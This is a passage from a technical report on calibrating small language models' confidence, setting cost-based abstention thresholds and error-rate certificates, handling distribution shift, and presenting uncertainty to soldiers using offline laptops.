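The measured value was 0.283. Shen limited T to 100, which still turns a stated 95% into 50.7%, so the result should be slightly above the floor. In eight of the 22 combinations, the best T reached that limit. Shen reports that all eight ended within one percentage point of their floor, but according to the published accuracies, only five did. The other three were 1.5 to 3.0 points above it, which is consistent with the proof but a looser match than Shen reports.

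Platt scaling can push scores below 50% because it includes an offset, b. With illustrative values of a = 0.1 and b = −1.5, stated confidences of 80%, 90% and 95% become 20%, 22% and 23%. Platt scaling reduced the measured ECE to 0.060. This does not make the model more useful, but it gives the software grounds to withhold the model's answers.

The 50% floor applies to a single confidence figure. When the software scales the logits of four options, a large T moves the top probability toward 25%, so a model with 22.4% accuracy could come much closer to calibration. A unit with access to the logits may therefore need only temperature scaling in cases where a unit that uses stated confidence needs Platt scaling.

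### What an error costs and what silence costs

A corrected score can serve as an estimate of p, the chance that an answer is right. Let a wrong answer cost E, a withheld answer cost S, and a right answer nothing. Showing the answer then costs (1 − p) × E on average. The software should show it when this is less than the cost of withholding it:

(1 − p) × E < S

p > 1 − S/E

The rule grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) credit the cost-based form to a paper Chow published in 1970. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with its 4-point penalty, is equivalent to setting E = 5 and S = 1, where both are measured from the 1 point given for a right answer.

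Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and forwarding a question over a working link carries a penalty of 1, for the delay and bandwidth. The threshold is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. When the link fails, withholding an answer leaves the soldier with nothing. If the penalty for that is 4, the threshold falls to 1 − 4/10 = 0.60. If the question concerns a drug dose and the penalty for a wrong answer is 100, the threshold without the link is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96.

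Losing reachback can therefore make it rational to accept weaker answers just when nobody can check them. An answer scoring 0.70 would go to the rear for checking while the link works, but appear on the soldier's screen once it is gone.

The next table shows this calculation for 100 questions with well-calibrated scores: 50 answers at 0.95, 30 at 0.75 and 20 at 0.40. The penalty for an error is 10.

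| Situation | Threshold | Answers shown unchecked | Expected errors among them | Other questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link up | 0.90 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 forwarded | 75 |
| Link down, old threshold | 0.90 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 blank | 225 |
| Link down, new threshold | 0.60 | 80 | 10 | 20 blank | 180 |

Lowering the threshold reduces the total penalty by 45, but it quadruples the number of wrong answers that reach the soldier. It also doesn't make up for losing the link, since the total is still more than twice what it was before. If the penalty for an error is 100, the threshold of 0.96 leaves all 100 questions blank, for a total penalty of 400, compared with 450 for showing the 50 best answers.

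The threshold falls only if the penalty for abstaining rises by a larger factor than the penalty for an error, and losing the link could raise both. While the link works, an analyst who reviews the day's answers may catch a wrong part number before anyone acts on it. Without that review, the penalty for the same error might be 40 instead of 10. With a penalty of 4 for abstaining, the threshold would then be 1 − 4/40 = 0.90, the same as before the link dropped, and lowering it would be a mistake.

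Penalties also differ from question to question. The 2023 paper *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* lets the penalty for not answering vary by case, and its threshold changes accordingly. A soldier who needs a tire pressure can look at the sidewall, so leaving that question unanswered does little harm. Before deployment, the unit's medical and maintenance staff could fill in a short table of penalties by question type for the software to use.

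Commanders may find it hard to say how many delayed repairs equal one wrong dose. Franc and colleagues point out that the penalty for withholding an answer is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the penalty for an error. Commanders could instead cap the error rate among the answers shown and answer as many questions as that allows, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which shows an answer when its chance of being wrong is below some threshold and, where necessary, decides at random whether to show an answer exactly at the threshold.

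With a 10% cap, for instance, the software could show the 50 answers at 0.95 and a random 16 of the 30 at 0.75. Each of those 16 has a 25% chance of being wrong, although the average over all 66 is just under 10%. A cap also stays the same when the link fails, unless somebody changes it, whereas the cost rule requires the unit to reconsider when to answer.

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities, so calibration matters even though it doesn't change the ranking of answers. It changes which point the threshold selects on the existing trade-off between coverage and risk. At a threshold of 0.60, Qwen2.5-0.5B would show nearly all of its TruthfulQA answers with raw scores, more than three quarters of them wrong, and none after Platt scaling. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no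 longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for separate classes do better.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A unit could skip the scoring software if the model reliably followed an instruction to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than a program that always abstains.

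Adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the same increase in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked the model to give the answer or abstain under the rule. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the stated penalty for errors and found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the reward.

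When ordinary code compares the score with the threshold, a stricter threshold never increases coverage. Moon used labelled questions to correct P(True) and applied the threshold outside the model. This clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the method did worse than the prompt at 0.75. A developer still needs labelled questions from the soldiers' own subjects, because the code will apply the threshold even if the estimate is bad.

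### Cascades and the missing larger model

Engineers already use confidence thresholds widely in cascades, where a small model answers first and passes low-confidence questions to a larger one. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) explains that a local device usually forwards a question to a data center when the small model's top probability is below a preset value. The paper notes that this value is typically one minus the tolerated failure rate, but that setting it this way does not by itself guarantee that failures stay within that rate.

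A low score is a reason to forward a question only if the larger model is likely to do better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule compares the two models. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of being right and forwarding costs F, the software should forward when

p₂ − p₁ > F/E

With F = 1 and E = 10, forwarding is worthwhile only when the larger model is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. If the larger model is always right, the small model should forward everything it scores below 0.90, as in the example above. The threshold drops to 0.70 if the larger model is right 80% of the time, and to 0.40 on a subject where it is right only half the time.

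A plain threshold on p₁ works best when the larger model is about equally reliable on every question. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it can fail when the larger model is a specialist, when the answer key contains many errors, or when the questions change after training. For example, a model in a data center might answer pharmacology questions far better than the laptop's model but have no information about a radio the unit received last month. Forwarding a question about the radio because p₁ is low would waste a transmission and may reveal the unit's position.

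Cascades can work well when the larger model is good. *Intern-Decision*, a 2026 paper, reports a test of a 4-billion-parameter model of the same name on 111 hard questions. The small model alone got 82 right. When it passed the 42 questions on which its confidence was lowest to a larger model, the pair got 97 right, two fewer than the larger model alone, in about half the estimated time.

The totals also put bounds on what would happen if the link were cut and the software withheld those 42 answers. The larger model made 12 errors in all, so it got between 30 and 42 of the 42 right. The small model must therefore have got between 55 and 67 of the 69 questions it kept right, and between 15 and 27 of the 42 it passed on. A cut-off user would see 2 to 14 wrong answers instead of 29, but would lose at least 15 right ones. As a group, the withheld answers were between 36% and 64% accurate. With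 a penalty of 10 for an error and 4 for silence, most of that range is below the threshold of 0.60, so withholding the whole group would probably still be the better choice.

Developers usually tune a cascade's threshold to save money and time, so it poorly reflects the harm of leaving a question unanswered. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 on the scoring of student work and chose the cheapest that stayed close to the large model's agreement score. For one pair of Claude models, the 2026 paper reports a 76% lower cost and a 61% lower median delay than the large model alone. This method works only if every forwarded question gets an answer. Once the link fails, the unit has to recalculate the threshold from the harm of leaving a question unanswered.

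Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a person as the last resort. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answers first, an 8-billion-parameter one takes over when confidence is low, and a human expert receives what remains uncertain. The system minimizes

P(shown answer is wrong) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(question goes to the expert)

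The paper sets λ_a to 0.1, so the penalty for calling the expert is a tenth of the penalty for an error. If there were no penalty for computing, the cost rule would give a threshold of 0.90, the same as in the example with a working link.

The system's success depended on which model checked the first answer. When the 1-billion-parameter model checked its own answer with P(True), the system gained no more accuracy per unit of computing than a simple mix of the two models. When the 8-billion-parameter model did the checking, the gain per unit of computing rose by 118% on easy science questions and 38% on harder ones. Neither checker gave a clear gain on two sets of medical exam questions. This is discouraging for the medic, although these were civilian multiple-choice questions.

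Both Llama models would fit on one laptop, so a unit could keep this part of the cascade without a link, but its knowledge would be limited to that of the 8-billion-parameter model. If the checker runs in a data center instead, the unit loses its best confidence score as well as the better answers when the link fails. The developer would need to fit a separate correction and threshold to the laptop's own score beforehand. Fanconi and van der Schaar also let their system adjust its thresholds using the expert's answers. A disconnected laptop receives none, so it has to use the thresholds it had when the link failed.

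## Guaranteed error rates and the conditions that break them

The developer has to establish before deployment that the chosen threshold is safe, and a test with no errors isn't enough to show this. A model that is wrong one time in ten will get 20 answers in a row right about 12% of the time. A risk certificate accounts for this luck. It is a statistical guarantee, based on labelled test questions, that selective risk stays under a set limit.

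### From labelled questions to a certified threshold

The developer first collects questions like those the unit will ask, with the right answers, and runs the model on them, after which the method requires only counting and one formula.

1. Choose a risk limit, such as 10%, and a tolerated chance δ that the certificate is wrong, usually 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds without looking at which answers are right.
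3. For each threshold, count the answers it keeps, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Divide δ by the number of thresholds.
5. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for each threshold. This is the error rate p at which a model would make k errors or fewer in n answers with a probability of only δ (after the division in step 4):

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

6. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, the model gets no certificate, and the software withholds every answer.

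Step 4 needs the division because every extra threshold is another chance for an unsafe one to pass by luck. In this invented example, a developer tries four thresholds on 200 questions with a limit of 10%.

| Threshold | Answers kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, uncorrected | Upper bound, corrected for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
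| 0.90 | 110 | 3 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| 0.60 | 190 | 19 | 10.0% | 14.3% | 16.0% |

Without the correction, the developer would choose 0.80 and answer 75% of questions. With it, the choice is 0.90 and the coverage is 55%.

The 95% confidence means that if many developers each drew their own labelled questions and followed these steps, at most 5% of them would certify a threshold whose true risk is above the limit. The limit applies to the average over all the answers shown, so it doesn't bound the risk for a particular dose. The guarantee also requires that the unit's questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, and that the model and its settings stay the same.

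### How many labelled answers a certificate needs

With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the number of kept answers needed is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For a 10% limit at 95% confidence, this gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 = 28.4, or 29 answers.

| Risk limit | No errors, one threshold | One error, one threshold | No errors, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 27 |
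| 10% | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 597 |

These counts include only kept answers, so if the threshold keeps half of all answers, the developer needs about twice as many labelled questions. Hager and colleagues gave a cost of about $300 per question for a graduate-level test. At that rate, 299 questions would cost about $90,000, and a single error among them would mean that 299 were too few for a 1% limit.

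A developer can avoid correcting for multiple tests by testing thresholds in a fixed order. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ however many thresholds follow. However, stopping at the first failure can miss later thresholds that would have passed, as happened in one of the paper's runs when the strictest threshold failed. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold that keeps enough answers to have a realistic chance of passing.

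### Certificates that small models have obtained

Shen applied the corrected procedure to stated confidence, using 200 labelled questions for each of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Three combinations passed at a limit of 20%.

| Model and benchmark | Coverage | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

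At a limit of 10%, none passed, although Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.2% of ARC questions wrong in testing. This is because the sample was small. With 20 candidate thresholds, a developer who keeps all 200 answers can allow at most 8 errors, but an error rate of 8.2% would produce about 16. Keeping only the 100 most confident answers would allow at most 2 errors, and stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to reach that.

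Luck also affects which models pass. Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B but got no certificate at 20%. With 20 thresholds and all 200 answers kept, the procedure allows 24 errors. Gemma3-12B would make about 22 errors in 200 and Qwen2.5-7B about 24, based on their accuracy on the test questions, so a different draw of questions could have reversed the result. Failing to get a certificate from a small sample doesn't mean the model is unsafe.

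Salem and colleagues used about 586 labelled questions and a better signal, the probability of the chosen option. They set an error limit of 10% at 95% confidence and repeated the test 500 times with different random halves of ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Coverage | Average error rate | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
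| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The last column should be about 5% or less. Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number, which is a more likely cause of the higher values than the one they give, the small number of labelled questions. Having few labelled questions makes the bound loose, and a loose bound should make the method more cautious. Chance in the test half would also push some trials over the limit. When they used a stricter setting for Qwen3-4B, lowering δ from 5% to 2.5%, the share of trials over the limit fell to 5.4% and coverage fell by only two points.

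At the same 10% error limit, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none of the questions on the harder MMLU-Pro, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1%. A certificate can't make a weak model useful on hard questions. If military questions are that hard for a 4-billion-parameter model, a unit that insists on a 10% limit would get no answers.

### When the unit's questions differ from the labelled ones

A single threshold sets an average error rate across easy and hard questions, so the rate depends on the mix. Suppose that 2% of the answers the model keeps are wrong on easy questions, 6% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 8%. If half of the kept answers are instead on hard questions, a third on medium ones and a sixth on easy ones, it rises to 10.3%, even though the model is no less accurate at any level of difficulty.

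Salem and colleagues tested nearly this change. They calibrated on equal numbers of hard, medium and easy questions, then tested on a mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Most of these trials probably exceeded the limit only slightly, since Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%.

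"Hard" questions were first defined by the model's own uncertainty, which could have built the failure into the test. When a different model's score was used to define difficulty, the failure remained, with shares of 31%, 36% and 39%, though it was smaller for Qwen3-4B. The failure was worse under a more extreme change. With a threshold calibrated only on easy questions, Qwen3-4B got 23.3% of its answers to hard ones wrong.

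Error rates can exceed the limit even further when thresholds are applied to a different subject. Shen applied thresholds chosen for a 20% error limit on ARC to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 95.9% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

Saeed and colleagues compared two confidence scores under such changes. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four everyday tasks, such as sorting news stories and answering yes-or-no questions, and then certified thresholds at a 10% limit with 90% confidence. They tested each model in nine changed settings, including bank customers' requests with 77 possible answers. Each model had three training runs, which gave 27 tests per model.

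When the score was the probability of the top option, the 0.6B model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests and the 4B model in 5. A learned score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the top probability can't suit tasks with very different numbers of options. The learned score needs no labels from the new setting, but its developers trained it and certified its threshold partly on two extra tasks used to simulate a change of setting.

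Neither score works well when the correct answer isn't among the options. After the researchers removed the correct option from each question, making every remaining answer wrong, the learned score withheld only 36% of the 0.6B model's answers and 17% of the 4B model's.

### A separate threshold for each group

If hard questions push the error rate over the limit, the developer can certify a separate threshold for each kind of question. In the test with more hard questions, using separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions kept the error rates of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under the limit in every trial, but Gemma-3-4B still exceeded it in 11% of trials.

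Salem and colleagues' full method also divides δ among all the groups. If a narrow group has too few labelled questions, or its own threshold rejects the answer, the method uses a broader group's threshold. It had these effects when the mix of questions was unchanged.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold → groups | Average error rate | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% → 47.8% | 7.0% → 1.8% | 11.0% → 0% |
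| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% → 47.5% | 6.7% → 2.0% | 9.0% → 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% → 8.4% | 5.4% → 2.5% | 9.4% → 3.0% |

The researchers tested whether the improvement came from the groups or from the lower coverage. They set a single threshold to give the same coverage as the group method and compared how often the worst difficulty group exceeded the limit. With the original mix of questions, it did so in 1.0% to 2.4% of trials under either method. With more hard questions, the two methods were equal for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the group method was somewhat better for Gemma-3-4B (5.4% of trials against 8.6%). With the ordinary single threshold, which had higher coverage, the worst group exceeded the limit in 70% to 96% of trials.

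Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions. The group method adds a way to find a safe level of coverage, since the matched threshold used knowledge that a developer wouldn't have. A developer could probably get similar protection more simply by certifying one threshold at a much lower limit, such as 2%. That takes at least 149 kept answers without an error.

The 70% to 96% figure is a concern even where nothing changes, because a certificate can hold on average while the error rate on the hardest kind of question is nearly always over the limit. If the hardest questions are medical, a certificate based mainly on questions about tire pressures and radio settings gives the medic little protection. Medical questions would need their own labelled set and certificate.

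### When the prompt or the precision changes

A software update can invalidate an error-rate guarantee even if the soldiers' questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues certified thresholds with one prompt and then switched to a prompt with an instruction to reason first.

| Model | Original prompt: coverage, error rate | Reasoning prompt, old threshold | Reasoning prompt, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
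| Qwen3-4B | 86.9%, 7.3% | 67.4%, 20.3% | 36.0%, 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9%, 7.7% | 52.5%, 4.3% | 64.0%, 7.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.1%, 7.3% | 35.4%, 4.8% | 46.0%, 7.1% |

Qwen3-4B answered fewer questions than before but gave more than twice as many wrong answers, about 14 per 100 questions instead of 6. The other two models became more cautious than necessary. Salem and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's result to more spread-out probabilities. That would explain why it answered fewer questions, but it doesn't by itself explain why the answers it did give were worse. The software may have read the letter probabilities before the model had finished reasoning, a fault that Karmakar and Chatterjee found in their own scoring. Whatever the cause, one model's response could not have been predicted from another's. A third prompt, in formal language, hardly changed Qwen3-4B's error rate but brought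 Llama-3.1-8B's to 9.9%, almost at the limit.

When the researchers set a new threshold for each precision, average error rates stayed under 10%. From 16 to 4 bits, coverage fell from 84.9% to 75.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 61.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B it fell from 29.4% to 5.8%, although accuracy dropped by less than four points. Gemma's average error rate at 4 bits was only 2.5%, but 15% of trials exceeded the 10% limit, because a typical test showed about 34 answers and four errors were enough to exceed it.

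That experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer certifies the 16-bit model and ships the 4-bit one with the old threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) come closer to testing this in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They studied a related guarantee, that the set of options the software shows should contain the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining three precisions with four temperatures.

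When the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, their prediction sets for MMLU-Pro contained the right option 90.2% of the time if calibration had used the same configuration. Calibrating with one of the other 11 configurations lowered this to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. On a set of commands for phone apps, calibrating with a different configuration changed the average little.

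Rounding may not have caused the drop, because nine of the other 11 configurations also had a different temperature, which can by itself move a score across a fixed threshold. The figures also describe sets of options, so they can't be read as error rates for single answers.

When the configuration in use is unknown, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate each configuration separately and use the one that gives the largest sets. This restored 90% coverage in nearly every case, but it assumes that the actual configuration is among those tested and that the questions haven't changed. It also makes the sets long. Even when calibration matched the configuration in use, they contained six to eight of MMLU-Pro's ten options on average. A unit controls its own laptop, so the developer can take the easier route of certifying the exact model file, prompt, temperature and software that will ship, and preventing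 users from changing them.

### Detecting a change without labelled answers

Software can detect a change in the questions without knowing any right answers. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 ordinary questions followed by 200 in which some or all came from a changed setting. One detector measured how far each question's internal representation lay from those of ordinary questions and kept a running total of the excess distance. When all the later questions came from a new subject or included unfamiliar kinds of request, it raised an alarm in 97% to 98% of streams, after 6 to 12 questions on average.

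The same detector missed almost every change in the proportions of familiar questions, because each question looked normal and the model stayed confident. A test that compared the mix of the model's recent answers with the usual mix caught 95% to 99% of these changes, after about 36 questions, but gave false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. The test needs a fixed list of possible answers, so for open questions a developer would have to compare something else, such as the mix of subjects.

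An alarm indicates that the questions have changed, but the change may not matter. In these tests, changed proportions didn't lower accuracy. Saeed and colleagues had the software respond to an alarm by switching to a stricter threshold, which is safer only if the model's most confident answers are still its best ones. On general exam questions, the share of streams over the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the 0.6B model, but only from 100% to 84% for the 4B model, which was confident in its errors. On one set of unfamiliar requests, the stricter threshold cut the 0.6B model's coverage from 14% to 5% and raised the share of streams over the limit from 20% to 38%.

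Some changes alter the right answers without altering the questions. Suppose a revised manual changes the torque for a wheel nut. Soldiers ask the same question in the same words, and the model gives the old figure with the same confidence as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines this kind of change and concludes that the inputs then contain no information that could correct the threshold. When the change affected 2.5% of outcomes, monitoring detected it only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. A unit would need notice of the revision, and that notice normally comes over the link.

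### What a cut-off unit can repair

If the developer has stored the labelled questions on the laptop, a unit can recalibrate the model on its own after the prompt or precision changes. At 2.55 seconds per question, the slowest speed in Shen's tests, rerunning 200 questions takes about eight and a half minutes. The software can then set a new threshold and, if the model passes, issue a new certificate.

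The software can also correct for a changed mix of known subjects, with some loss of data or coverage. Suppose the stored set has 100 medical and 100 repair questions, and the log shows that 80% of recent questions were medical. The software can recertify on all 100 medical questions and a random 25 repair questions, which leaves 125 labelled questions instead of 200. This assumes that the error rate within each subject has stayed the same. *Available Guardrails* tested a version that reweights the labelled examples. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of its answers that were right fell to 75.3%. Exact weights raised that share to 93.5% but cut coverage to 45.5%. Weights estimated from the data gave higher coverage but lower accuracy.

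Reweighting old questions helps much less when the subject is new. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge. With the old threshold, the model answered 28.8% of questions, and reweighting raised this to about 38%. Using labelled questions from the new task worked far better once there were enough of them.

| Labelled questions from the new task | Coverage at the 10% limit |
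|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

The zero for 25 questions follows from the arithmetic, since even a perfect record needs 29 kept answers.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes correcting confidence scores using agreement instead of labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. According to the paper, such a change voids the statistical guarantee. Agreement also can't expose a misconception that the model repeats.

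A disconnected unit has few labelled answers with which to certify a threshold. Suppose soldiers ask 20 questions a day, the software answers half, and the unit later learns the right answer to a fifth of those, which gives two labelled answers a day. Certifying a single threshold at a 10% error limit with 95% confidence would then take 15 days if the model made no errors on the labelled questions and 23 days if it made one. If the software tested the threshold again after each new label and stopped at the first success, the 95% confidence would no longer hold, for the same reason that trying many thresholds weakens it.

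The labels would also be a poor sample. A soldier finds out that a torque setting was wrong when the bolt shears, but may never learn whether a dose was right. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, but its error rate never exceeded the limit. Most of its answers were right, so most flips turned a right answer into an apparent error and made the method more cautious. A hurried medic is more likely to accept a fluent wrong answer as right. Those errors would go uncounted, and the software could certify a threshold that is too low.

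## What the operator does with a low score or a missing answer

Once the link fails, only the soldier with the laptop can catch a wrong answer. Unlike an analyst in the rear, the soldier can often supply a detail missing from the question by looking. A medic can judge the casualty's size, read the concentration on the vial and see which drugs a comrade has already given, and a mechanic can look at the bolt.

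The analyst has the sources and usually more time than a soldier under fire. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, directs US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, point out gaps in their knowledge and assess alternative explanations. The soldier can do little of this. For example, a medic who has forgotten the right dose can't work it out by looking at the casualty.

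### Numerical scores

A confidence score could bring people's trust in the system closer to what it deserves, and it could improve their final decisions. Better-placed trust doesn't guarantee better decisions, because someone who doubts an answer may still not know the right one.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had degrees but no medical jobs, and they could follow links or search the web before deciding. Each of four groups saw a different display.

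| Display of uncertainty | Final answers right | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| One figure for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| One figure per reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. A single figure, the display closest to the medic's 0.55, made people less sure of their own answers. That may have been a healthy adjustment, since they rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 while getting a third of the questions wrong. An overconfident score could make people more sure of their answers, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that people whose self-confidence follows the AI's may misjudge their own ability.

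The quality of the scores limits what this experiment can show. The single figure was the model's stated confidence, and the researchers deliberately kept overconfident scores, so a better signal might have helped more.

The participants' access to web search also matters. Accepting every answer would have made them right 50% of the time, so their own knowledge and checking added about 16 percentage points. A disconnected soldier has no search engine. The nearest substitute is a set of documents on the laptop, and the wrong display could discourage people from opening them. Participants clicked links in 32% of trials when shown a figure for each reasoning step, compared with 56% when shown no figures. The paper gives lower click rates for the same group elsewhere, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

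Correcting the scores may not change behavior either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of 30 people, who each saw 20 rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Isotonic regression cut the forecasting model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008. Reported trust did not differ between versions, and calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. A second experiment, on loan approvals, led to the same conclusion.

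Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also allowed for the way people misjudge probabilities. They used a formula from behavioral economics for the perceived value of a reported probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

By this formula, people treat a reported 90% as about 79%. A developer who wants soldiers to treat a true 80% as 80% would have to display about 91%. Anyone who took the 91% literally would be overconfident. Also, following a prediction more closely helps only if the prediction is good.

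People can also learn to correct a misleading score themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right in each of 50 rounds and got immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

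The experiment's conditions were much easier than those a small model's user would face. Its confidence distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.998, while the best AUROC for stated confidence in Shen's laptop tests was 0.655. A unit that learned the right answer to two questions a day would need 25 days to complete 50 rounds of feedback.

### Hedged wording

The software could put doubt into words instead. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers carried a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but..."). First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and made their final answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had weaker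 effects that were not statistically significant.

This is better evidence of improved decisions than the work on numerical scores, but the result may not carry over to a more accurate model. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped because general caution is useful when half of all answers are wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who abandons an answer because of a random hedge will discard a correct one nine times in ten.

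Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every published percentage is a multiple of 4, which would fit about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may be partly noise. Still, a developer shouldn't let the model pick its own phrase. Ordinary code could choose one from a fixed list based on the corrected score.

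*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) defines two gaps that uncertainty phrasing could narrow. The calibration gap is the difference in reliability between the model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), uncertainty phrasing can help users better gauge accuracy. But if a small model's score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, users would still struggle to tell them apart even if the discrimination gap closed.

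### West Point cadets and tested advisers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant military experiment. In it, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

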